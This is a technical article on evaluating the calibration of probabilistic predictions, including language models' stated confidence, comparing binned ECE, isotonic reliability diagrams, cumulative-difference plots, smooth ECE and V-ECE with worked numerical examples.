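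For part-of-speech tagging, they compared a hidden Markov model, which describes how a sequence of tags could generate the words, with a conditional random field, which predicts the tags directly from the words. They trained the conditional random field on only 3,000 of the 11,772 training sentences so that both models would be about 88.7 per cent accurate. The hidden Markov model was very underconfident, while the conditional random field was overconfident but had a lower overall calibration error. The conditional random field was significantly better calibrated for 39 of the 47 tags, but the two were about equal for singular nouns. The hidden Markov model was better calibrated for 29 of the 100 most common pairs of consecutive tags. Someone who cares about particular tags therefore needs to check those tags separately.

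Their best-calibrated model handled coreference, deciding whether two phrases refer to the same person or thing. They drew 1,000 possible groupings of the phrases in each of 404 documents and scored each pair by the share of groupings that put its two phrases together. Across 4.3 million pairs, the RMS error was below 1 per cent, although the model was slightly overconfident from the middle of the scale upward. The RMS error can be low despite such errors when few scores lie in the middle. If 1 per cent of the pairs had a gap of 0.09 and the rest had none, the RMS error would be 0.009.

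### Current language models

ConfidenceBench has 200 questions, 50 each on spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, recalling a particular word from a well-known text, and facts that a model has no way of knowing. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran every question three times on each model and gave the set once to a human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. They calculated the ECE with ten fixed-width bins.

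| Respondent | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's calibration curve was almost flat, so its confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. Most of its error came from high confidence on spatial and word-recall questions. Many models were underconfident at the low end of the scale. On unknowable questions they gave a confidence of 25 per cent, the chance of a random guess being right, but were right considerably more often. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four question types.

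The small differences near the top of the table are hard to interpret, because even a perfectly calibrated respondent with 200 confidences spread evenly over the scale would have an ECE of about 0.07 by chance. Refusals also affect the low end, because ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave each one a random answer and a confidence of 25 per cent, which is calibrated by design. Almost 19 per cent of GPT-5 Nano's responses were refusals.

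Other studies find that the direction of the error depends on how hard the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered test of 11 models on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88 per cent and average accuracy was 79 per cent. The models were overconfident on difficult logic problems from law-school entrance tests but mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

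One of the six sets, LifeEval, varies the difficulty while keeping the task the same. A model is told a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability, so there is no sampling noise from the labels. The models' confidence changed too little with difficulty. It averaged 34.2 per cent for the 1-year range, where the actual probability was 9.6 per cent, and 80.5 per cent for the 20-year range, where the actual probability was 92.0 per cent. This problem was much more pronounced in ordinary chat models (average ECE 0.150) than in models trained to reason at length (0.037).

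How a model expresses its confidence also affects where the error appears. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, on ten-choice exam questions and found that it answered 15.7 per cent correctly. The ECE was 0.783 for the confidence the model stated in words and 0.497 for the probabilities it gave to the answer tokens. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 94 per cent by the first measure and 65 per cent by the second.

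Some large reported errors arise because the scores and the outcomes refer to different events. Nel reports a gap of 0.62 for GPT-5.2 between scores of 0.9 and 1. But GPT-5.2 had apparently stated its confidence in its own answer, even when that answer was "no", rather than the probability of "yes". Of its 300 scores, 299 were at least 0.5, although only 40 per cent of the outcomes were "yes" and 65 per cent of its answers were right. Nel also counted how many answers with more than 90 per cent confidence were wrong. The figure was 27.7 per cent, which implies a gap of about 0.24, so the model was still overconfident, but far less so than the published bins suggest.

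### Is the middle of the scale the worst?

Several results suggest that calibration is worst in the middle of the scale. In one bin of scores from Keith and colleagues' parser, the average score was near 0.60 but 52.8 per cent of the edges were correct, and the coreference model was overconfident from the middle up. Part of this pattern arises because the same error in log-odds produces a larger gap in probability near 0.5 than near 0 or 1. If all of a model's log-odds are too high by 0.7, the absolute gap is 0.17 at a score of 0.5, 0.08 at 0.9 and 0.01 at 0.99.

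Other kinds of error are largest elsewhere on the scale. Suppose a model's log-odds are all twice as far from zero as they should be. A score of 0.5 is then exactly right, but a score of 0.7 is too high by 0.10, 0.9 by 0.15, and 0.99 by 0.08. The largest absolute gaps are near 0.1 and 0.9.

Sparse bins can also make the middle of the scale look worse than it is. Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts had gaps of +0.21, −0.08, +0.21 and +0.17 in the four bins from 0.5 to 0.9. A model's calibration is unlikely to be this uneven, and with only 16 to 34 predictions per bin, the standard errors are between 0.08 and 0.12. Together, the four bins contain 103 predictions with an average score of 0.675, and 55.3 per cent of those predictions came true. The gap of 0.12 is about 2.5 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence of overestimation but doesn't show where in the range it is largest.

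Part of this gap may also come from a mismatch between answers and scores. If every score above 0.5 meant "yes", the model would have been right 198 times, but Nel reports an accuracy of 69.3 per cent, or 208 right answers. At least ten answers therefore disagreed with their scores, and some of those scores may have measured confidence in a "no".

This model's gap was larger for predictions between 0.9 and 1 than in the middle of the scale. It was 0.25 in that top bin, where six of the 20 predictions failed when about one failure was expected. In log-odds, the gap was 1.4 in the lowest bin, 2.0 in the highest, and at most 1.0 in the bins between them.

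A small middle bin can still contain a real error. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) gives the count in every bin for two language models after temperature scaling. For Jais on 1,408 English questions, the results were:

| Mean confidence | Accuracy | Questions | Share of ECE | Share of squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.285 | 0.244 | 213 | 18% | 7% |
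| 0.345 | 0.333 | 869 | 22% | 2% |
| 0.440 | 0.491 | 265 | 28% | 13% |
| 0.532 | 0.787 | 61 | 32% | 77% |

The last bin holds 4 per cent of the questions but accounts for 77 per cent of the squared error. Its gap is nearly five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Jais was underconfident in this bin, whereas the parser and the constructed model were overconfident in the middle. Jais had no confidences near 1 after temperature scaling, so this bin is the top of its range.

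Unlike sparse bins, which can exaggerate the largest gaps, bins that are too wide usually understate them. A large gap in a wide bin can be real, but you can't tell from the bin which scores produce it. There is good evidence that some models, including the constructed one, overestimate in the middle of the scale, but the error is not always largest there.

### Errors that cancel within a score band

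Narrow bins can't reveal every error. If two kinds of input have the same score but different true frequencies, overestimates for one can cancel underestimates for the other.

Suppose that 1,000 of the 1,500 constructed predictions above 0.98 are answers to English questions and 500 are answers to Welsh ones, with an average score of 0.995 in both languages. One English answer and 14 Welsh answers are wrong. The scores imply a failure rate of 0.5 per cent in each language, but the actual rate is 0.1 per cent in English and 2.8 per cent in Welsh. The gap between average score and accuracy is 0.005 for the whole group but 0.023 for Welsh. Dividing the group into narrower score ranges would not reveal this difference, because it depends on language rather than score.

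*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) gives a real example of this. Language models recommended items and stated their confidence, and the study checked whether the items existed in the catalog. Average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 per cent in all 12 test conditions, but the share of items that existed ranged from 39.0 to 99.4 per cent. If equal numbers of items from the two extreme conditions were pooled, 69 per cent would exist, which could look like good calibration.

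#### Checking by subgroup

When the relevant groups are known, such as languages, topics or sources, the analyst can compare the average score with the observed frequency for each group within each score band. It is best to choose the groups beforehand, because a search through hundreds of them will turn up large gaps by chance. Each comparison also needs its own confidence interval, since a group has fewer predictions than the whole band.

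A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires a model to be calibrated in every subgroup that a given set of rules can define, such as all users over 18. In *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance*, Barbera, Perini and colleagues (2026) note that such rules suit tables of data with meaningful columns but are much harder to apply to the internal features of a neural network, which have no obvious meaning. They also describe proximity bias, a tendency for calibration to be worse for unusual inputs, which have few similar cases.

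A subgroup can also be part of an answer, such as a single claim. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that users can't tell which claims to trust from a single confidence of 0.7 for a whole response. They split responses into separate claims and scored each one. For GPT-4o, the ECE was 0.006 on trivia questions and 0.412 on questions built around common misconceptions. The scoring method may explain some of this difference, because the trivia scores came from agreement between repeated answers and the misconception scores came from the model's own checking. With temperature scaling of response-level scores, the ECE was 0.096 on the trivia questions and 0.118 on the misconception questions.

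#### Comparing similar inputs

Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2021), in *Local Calibration*, look for cancellation without naming any groups. For an input x, their local calibration error (LCE) is

LCE(x) = | Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ)(qᵢ − yᵢ) / Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) |

where the sums cover all predictions in the same score bin as x. The weight k is close to 1 for inputs similar to x and close to 0 for very different ones. To measure similarity between pictures, they use the features that a separate neural network extracts from them. A setting called the bandwidth controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. With a very large bandwidth, every prediction counts equally and the LCE is the size of the bin's ordinary gap. With a very small one, each prediction is compared only with its own label.

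Luo and colleagues applied this to an image classifier on ImageNet with 15 fixed-width bins. In the bin with the smallest ordinary gap, 0.0061, the average LCE was 0.0411. They conclude that overconfident and underconfident predictions formed separate clusters of similar pictures. In the worst bin, the ordinary gap was 0.0746 and the average LCE was 0.0629, so there was little sign that overconfident and underconfident predictions were cancelling out.

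Some of the 0.0411 may be noise, which inflates the LCE as it does the ECE. One way to check is to shuffle the differences qᵢ − yᵢ among the inputs in the bin and recompute the LCE. Shuffling keeps the ordinary gap but removes any link between similar inputs. The original LCE is therefore evidence of cancellation only if it is clearly above the LCEs computed after shuffling.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, train a network to place inputs with similar calibration errors close together. The training penalizes inputs with too few neighbors, because the network could otherwise isolate every input and fit the noise in its label. On artificial data with one overconfident, one underconfident and one calibrated cluster, the overall diagram looked nearly perfect, but the network's estimated errors had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones.

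They then tested 12 language models on four sets of questions. For each of the 48 combinations, they used the estimates to pick out an overconfident and an underconfident part of the test set, and measured the calibration error in each. In 18 combinations, the error in the worse part was at least 0.06 higher than in the whole test set. These parts contained 41 per cent of the test cases on average. Choosing the worse of two parts exaggerates the difference somewhat, but they defined the parts without the labels used to measure the error.

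Recalibrating by score alone can't remove such errors, because it changes all predictions with the same score in the same way. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's tests, temperature scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration overall but often made it worse for inputs whose predictions had been well calibrated. Corrections based on similar inputs reduced the error in both the overconfident and underconfident parts.

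### Zooming in on a suspect bin

Once a bin looks suspicious, the analyst can take these steps:

1. Split the bin into narrower score ranges and see whether the gaps agree.
2. Split it by kind of input, using groups chosen in advance.
3. Draw more unlabeled predictions at random from the same score range and label them.
4. Use only the new labels to test whether the gap is real.
5. Combine old and new labels for the final estimate, with weights that undo the extra sampling.

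The fourth step is necessary because the bin was chosen for its large gap, which chance may have exaggerated. The new labels did not affect that choice.

In the constructed data, splitting the group from 0.5 to 0.9 into four bins leaves about 100 predictions in each, with a 95 per cent margin of about 0.10. Labeling 1,600 more predictions from that range would bring each bin to about 500 and reduce the margin to about 0.04. That is enough to distinguish a gap of 0.15 at one end of the range from a gap of 0.05 at the other.

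The group would then make up 2,000 of 11,600 labeled predictions, or 17 per cent, although it is only 4 per cent of what the model produces. If the analyst used the labeled counts as weights, the ECE would rise from 0.016 to 0.035 without any change in the model. The correct formula is

ECE = Σᵢ Wᵢ · |sᵢ − fᵢ|

where Wᵢ is the bin's share of the original predictions. The same weights apply to the squared error.

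Random sampling requires many labels when scores are near 0 or 1. To measure a failure rate of 1 per cent with a relative error of 10 per cent, an analyst needs about 100 failures and so about 10,000 labels. Concentrating on cases that look likely to fail can reduce the number needed. Suppose a model gives 100,000 answers a score above 0.98, and 2,000 of them conflict with a second model's output. The analyst labels all 2,000, plus a random 2,000 of the other 98,000, and finds 800 wrong answers in the first set and four in the second.

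Each answer in the second set represents 49 answers, so the estimated number of failures is 800 + 4 × 49 = 996, or 1.0 per cent. The relative error is about 10 per cent, using 4,000 labels instead of 10,000. That error depends heavily on the four failures in the random sample.

Here the weights are needed even within a single bin, because the analyst chose cases by something other than their score. If πₐ is the probability of selecting case a for labeling, its weight is 1/πₐ, and the bin's estimated frequency is

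f = Σ (yₐ/πₐ) / Σ (1/πₐ)

The average score needs the same weights. Without them, the failure rate in this example would appear to be 804/4,000, or 20 per cent.

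## Confirming the result without bins

Every gap measured so far depends on bin edges that an analyst or a formula set in advance. The methods in this section either fit the edges to the data or use none. They also have weaknesses near 0 and 1, so they work best alongside a binned check.

### Isotonic reliability diagrams

Small changes to the bins can transform a reliability diagram when there are few predictions. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 fixed-width bins, and got three drastically different pictures. Their alternative, called CORP, has no settings. It assumes that the true frequency never falls as the score rises, and it uses the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which is also the starting point for the test-based calibration error:

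1. Sort the predictions by score and give each distinct score its own bin, so that tied predictions stay together.
2. Look for neighboring bins where the observed frequency falls from the lower bin to the higher one.
3. Merge them and calculate the frequency of the merged bin.
4. Repeat until the frequency never falls.

Here is the merging for eight predictions:

| Score | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
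|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After the first merges | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Final frequency | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The labels fall from 1 to 0 between 0.05 and 0.10, and again between 0.90 and 0.95, so those pairs merge first. The frequency still falls from 1/2 to 0 at 0.40 and from 1 to 1/2 at 0.90, so each pair merges with one more neighbor. The diagram plots the final row against the scores. Its flat stretches are the bins, which here hold one, three, three and one predictions.

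The bins are wide where the true frequency is level, because noise keeps putting neighbors out of order and the algorithm merges them. They stay narrow where the frequency rises steeply, since neighbors there are seldom out of order for long. If each of the six groups in the constructed data had a single score, the algorithm would leave them unchanged, because their frequencies already rise from 0.01 to 0.99.

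CORP measures miscalibration as the drop in the Brier score when the final frequencies replace the original scores. For the eight predictions, the Brier score drops from 0.27 to 0.17, so the miscalibration is 0.10. For the six constructed groups, the miscalibration is 0.0012, the same as the squared calibration error.

The diagram gives a frequency of exactly 0 to all predictions below the lowest-scoring true case, and exactly 1 to all those above the highest-scoring false case. If 1 per cent of the lowest constructed predictions come true regardless of score, about 100 predictions on average will get a frequency of 0. A hundred cases without an event are compatible with a true rate of up to 3 per cent, so a frequency of 0 doesn't show that the event can't happen.

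Dimitriadis and colleagues offer two kinds of uncertainty band. A consistency band lies around the diagonal and shows how far the curve would stray from it if the model were calibrated. The analyst draws it by generating new labels from the scores, repeating the merging many times and taking percentiles of the resulting curves. A confidence band lies around the estimated curve and uses labels generated from the merged frequencies. Near the ends, where those frequencies are exactly 0 or 1, the new labels never vary, so the confidence band has almost no width. The consistency band is therefore safer when most scores lie near 0 or 1. Both bands assume independent cases.

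In simulations, Dimitriadis and colleagues compared CORP with 5, 10 and 50 fixed bins and with three rules for equal-mass bins. In one set of scores, three quarters came from a distribution concentrated near 0. CORP's estimates of the calibration curve were the most accurate at every sample size, and its advantage was largest when scores were unevenly distributed and had many distinct values. It was slightly less accurate than using very few bins only when the true curve was almost horizontal.

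#### If the true curve falls

Suppose 200 predictions have a score of 0.6 and 70 per cent of them come true, while another 200 have a score of 0.8 and only 50 per cent come true. CORP merges the two groups and shows 60 per cent for both. The first group then looks perfectly calibrated, although its scores are 0.10 too low, and the second group's scores look 0.20 too high when they are actually 0.30 too high. The average absolute error falls from 0.20 to 0.10. With unlimited data, forcing the curve to rise cannot increase the squared error, because the diagonal is also a rising curve.

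A long flat stretch can therefore mean either noise or a real fall, and comparing the frequencies in its lower and upper halves helps to tell which. In this example, the difference of 0.20 is about four standard errors, so the fall is real. In Nel's forecasting test, the frequency fell from 72 to 54 per cent between two neighboring bins with 29 and 24 predictions. That drop is only about 1.4 standard errors, so merging the bins is reasonable.

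### Cumulative differences

Another approach is to add up the errors from the lowest score to the highest. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, sort the N predictions by score and calculate a running sum for each position k:

C(k) = (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − qᵢ), summed over the k lowest scores

They plot C(k) against k/N. Between any two points, the slope of the line joining them is the observed frequency minus the average score, which is the gap with its sign reversed. The curve rises where scores are too low, falls where they are too high, and stays level where they are right. For the constructed data, it passes through these points:

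| Score reached | Share of horizontal axis | Height of curve | Slope since previous point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 60% | +0.0030 | +0.005 |
| 0.1 | 70% | +0.0040 | +0.01 |
| 0.5 | 74% | +0.0020 | −0.05 |
| 0.9 | 78% | −0.0040 | −0.15 |
| 0.98 | 85% | −0.0075 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 100% | −0.0083 | −0.005 |

Every prediction takes up the same width on the horizontal axis. Scores between 0.1 and 0.9 fill 80 per cent of the axis in an ordinary reliability diagram but only 8 per cent here, where their error appears as a short, steep drop. Scores near 0 and 1 fill most of the axis, but the slopes there are shallow because the absolute gaps between predicted and observed rates are small. The doubled failure rate above 0.98 lowers the curve by less than 0.001 across the last 15 per cent of the axis, so it is easy to miss without a separate plot of that group.

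The test statistic is the curve's range, its highest point minus its lowest, counting the starting point of 0. This equals the largest imbalance between expected and actual true cases in any run of neighboring predictions, divided by N. In the constructed data, the run is everything above 0.1, with 122.5 fewer true cases than the scores imply, so the range is 0.012. If the model is calibrated, the standard deviation of the curve's final height is

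σ = (1/N) √( Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) )

In large samples, a calibrated model's range averages 1.6σ and exceeds 2.5σ about 5 per cent of the time. Here σ is 0.0017, so the range is 7.2σ, far too large to be due to chance. The same test on the 6,000 lowest predictions alone gives 5.5σ, which confirms the error there.

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues applied the method to 1.28 million ImageNet pictures. The curve was level for scores of 0.97 and above, which made up a third of the data, so those scores were well calibrated. They report that no other plot they tried showed this conveniently, even with 1,024 bins. The curve for all pictures together rose by 0.033, but it fell by 0.08 for night snakes and rose by 0.12 for wild boars, another case of errors partly cancelling when groups are pooled. The pictures came from the standard training set, so the results don't show how well calibrated the network is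 on new ones.

They conclude that binned errors are largely unusable, but their comparison puts binning at a disadvantage. Their "ECE" weights each bin by its width instead of its number of predictions, which gives sparse bins a large influence. In their simulations of growing samples, each bin holds only 16 predictions regardless of sample size, so the noise never averages out.

The cumulative method can also miss large errors that alternate in sign, because the rises and falls in the curve cancel. For the same reason, its range is not an estimate of the ECE. In Chatterjee and Barber's example, the error alternates between 0.2 and −0.2 over 50 stretches of scores. If the scores are evenly spread, each stretch moves the curve by only 0.2/50 = 0.004. With 1,000 predictions, σ is 0.013, so the test would usually miss this error, while 50 bins that matched the stretches would show it clearly.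 Reading a slope from the plot also involves choosing how long a stretch to use, much like choosing a bin size.

Tied scores can cause a false alarm. If the 300 perfectly calibrated answers are tied at 0.90 and the 30 wrong ones come first, the curve drops by 0.09 before it returns to zero. That drop is 5.2σ, which would look like overwhelming evidence of miscalibration. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues put ties in random order, which makes such an alarm unlikely. Meta's *Source code for mcgrad.metrics*, which calculates the range, σ and the p-value, sorts by score alone and has no rule for ties. The safest remedy is to read the curve only at the end of each tied group, because the order within the group doesn't affect its value there.

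### Kernel smoothing and smooth ECE

Kernel smoothing replaces bins with a moving weighted average. The estimated frequency at a score q is

Σ K(q, qᵢ) · yᵢ / Σ K(q, qᵢ)

where the weight K is largest for predictions with scores close to q. The bandwidth does the job of bin width, with the same trade-off between noise and detail.

No single bandwidth works well when most scores lie near 0 or 1. Suppose we estimate the failure rate at a score q by giving equal weight to all constructed predictions within 0.05 of q. At a score of 0.995, the window would include some predictions below 0.98, which fail far more often, so the estimate would be roughly 2.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Using only predictions within 0.005 of q would avoid this, but at a score of 0.7 the window would contain only about ten predictions, and the estimated rate would have a standard error of 0.16.

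Using a fixed number of neighbors instead of a fixed width does not solve the problem. The 1,000 predictions nearest to 0.7 range from about 0.44 to 0.96, and more than half of them are in the crowded group above 0.9. About 72 per cent of the 1,000 come true, so a score of 0.7 would look almost perfectly calibrated, although the true frequency there is 0.55. Comparing the 72 per cent with the average score of the 1,000 predictions, which is 0.81, at least reveals a gap of 0.09.

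Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and colleagues (2024), in *From Uncertainty to Precision*, base their Local Calibration Score on a weighted version of this neighbor average. At evenly spaced points on the scale, they square the distance between the smoothed curve and the diagonal and weight the result by the density of scores there. They draw the curve only between the lowest and highest observed scores because it can be misleading outside that range.

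They tested the Local Calibration Score on simulated samples of 2,000 cases. It was close to zero for calibrated probabilities, while the ECE was not, and they concluded that the ECE is less suitable for yes/no events. But their ECE compares the average probability of the event with the share of correct yes/no decisions. A calibrated probability of 0.4 leads to the decision "no", which is right 60 per cent of the time, so their formula gives a gap of 0.2 even though the probability is calibrated. The ordinary ECE doesn't have this flaw. Most of the simulated probabilities also lay between about 0.3 and 0.8, so the test can't show how the Local Calibration Score behaves near 0 and 1.

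Smooth ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran proposed in 2024, smooths the differences y − q instead of the labels. Berta and colleagues describe the calculation:

1. Place each difference y − q on the scale at its score q.
2. Spread it out with a bell-shaped kernel of bandwidth h, folding back any part that extends below 0 or above 1.
3. Add up the spread-out differences at each point, take the absolute value, integrate over the scale and divide by N.
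4. Adjust h until the result equals h.

The last step removes the need to choose a bandwidth. For the constructed data, both the result and the bandwidth should be near 0.016. That is almost as wide as the group from 0 to 0.02, so smoothing would erase any detail within that group. It would have little effect on the total error, because the errors below 0.1 all have the same sign and don't cancel. Smooth ECE is therefore more reliable for measuring total error than for showing calibration near 0 and 1.

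### Held-out estimation with V-ECE

All the estimates of calibration error above use the same labels to find an error and to measure its size. V-ECE, the estimator from Berta and colleagues, separates the two tasks:

1. Divide the predictions at random into five parts.
2. Use four parts to fit a correction that turns each score into a better probability.
3. Apply the correction to the fifth part, and note whether it raises or lowers each score.
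4. Count y − q for each score it raises, q − y for each score it lowers, and 0 if the score stays the same.
5. Repeat for the other four parts and average over all N predictions.

If the true frequency at a score q is p, a correction in the right direction contributes |p − q| on average, and one in the wrong direction contributes −|p − q|. Correcting every score in the right direction therefore gives the true average absolute error, and any mistake lowers the average. In the constructed data, the right direction everywhere would give 0.0163. Reversing the direction for all 1,500 predictions above 0.98 would lower this only to 0.0148. The average is robust to such mistakes, but it also barely depends on whether the top scores are right.

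For a calibrated model, same-data binning gives a positive ECE because it measures each gap in whichever direction the labels happened to fall. V-ECE averages zero for the same model because it takes the direction from other labels, so the direction is right or wrong by chance.

For the squared error, V-ECE subtracts the Brier score of the corrected probabilities from that of the original scores. This estimate is exact only if the correction has the right size as well as the right direction. If the score is 0.70, the true frequency is 0.55 and the correction gives 0.60, the estimate is 0.15² − 0.05² = 0.020, while the true squared error is 0.15² = 0.0225.

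The recommended correction applies temperature scaling, then adds small decision trees to correct the remaining miscalibration. Berta and colleagues move every score slightly toward 0.5 before fitting to keep the log-odds finite, but they measure the error at the original scores. A negative total becomes 0, but negative results for individual parts must stay negative until they are averaged, because setting each to 0 would raise the average.

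V-ECE can also divide the absolute error into overconfidence and underconfidence. A model is overconfident when the outcome it favors is less likely than its score implies. In the constructed data, only the group with scores from 0.1 to 0.5 is underconfident, so overconfidence accounts for about 0.014 of the total error of 0.016, and underconfidence for about 0.002.

Berta and colleagues tested this division on artificial scores concentrated near 0 and 1. Averaged over ten runs, the estimated total was slightly below the true error. About 41 per cent of their scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 92 per cent in the constructed data.

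### How the estimates compare

Berta and colleagues benchmarked 17 estimators on the scores of 176 real classifiers for yes/no events. They used a separate model to learn each classifier's calibration curve, treated that curve as the truth, and drew three new sets of labels from it. The table gives their results for the absolute error.

| Method | Median of estimate ÷ true error | Share of estimates that were too high |
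|---|---|---|
| V-ECE | 0.84 | 27% |
| 15 equal-mass bins | 1.21 | 75% |
| 15 fixed-width bins | 1.33 | 88% |
| Average distance from the isotonic curve | 1.40 | 93% |
| Smooth ECE | 1.43 | 87% |
| Kernel estimator (KDE-ECE) | 2.20 | 97% |

The kernel estimator was the least accurate, with a median estimate of the squared error seven times the true value. It uses the bandwidth that best fits the distribution of scores rather than the calibration curve. When scores are crowded together, this probably makes the bandwidth so small that the curve is mostly noise where scores are sparse. When Berta and colleagues used the same curve only to choose the direction of each correction, the median ratio fell from 2.20 to 0.67.

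CORP's Brier-based measure was also too high, with a median of 4.3 times the true squared error. The isotonic diagram is still useful, but the measure needs to be compared with its value when labels are simulated as if the predictions were calibrated.

The debiased binned estimate from Kumar and colleagues is a strong choice for the squared error. Its median ratio was 0.97, while V-ECE captured less than half of the error. Berta and colleagues describe V-ECE as significantly more accurate overall, but their detailed results show no significant difference between the two estimates. The binned estimate is also thousands of times faster, although V-ECE takes only about 1.6 seconds per 1,000 predictions.

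An error estimate that is too high for every model can still rank the models correctly. Berta and colleagues ranked eight models on each of 22 data sets by absolute error. In their detailed results, the rank correlation with the true order was 0.79 for both the isotonic curve and 15 fixed-width bins, 0.78 for smooth ECE and 0.66 for V-ECE. The rankings may be less reliable if the models' scores are crowded to different degrees, because noise then inflates their estimated errors by different amounts.

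The benchmark comes from V-ECE's own developers, and its "true" curves may be rougher than real ones. Many of the classifiers were well calibrated, and all used tabular data, so the ratios may differ for language models.

### Which method to add

| Situation | Add to the binned check | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| A few hundred predictions or fewer | Isotonic diagram with a consistency band | Ignore frequencies of exactly 0 or 1 at the ends |
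| Many tied scores | Isotonic diagram, which keeps ties together | Read cumulative plots only at the end of each tied group |
| Rare events, or rare failures near 1 | Cumulative plot and test for that end of the scale alone | With fewer than about ten expected events, simulate the p-value |
| Comparing models on the same cases | Isotonic curve or smooth ECE for the order, V-ECE for the size of the absolute error | Check that the models' scores are similarly crowded |
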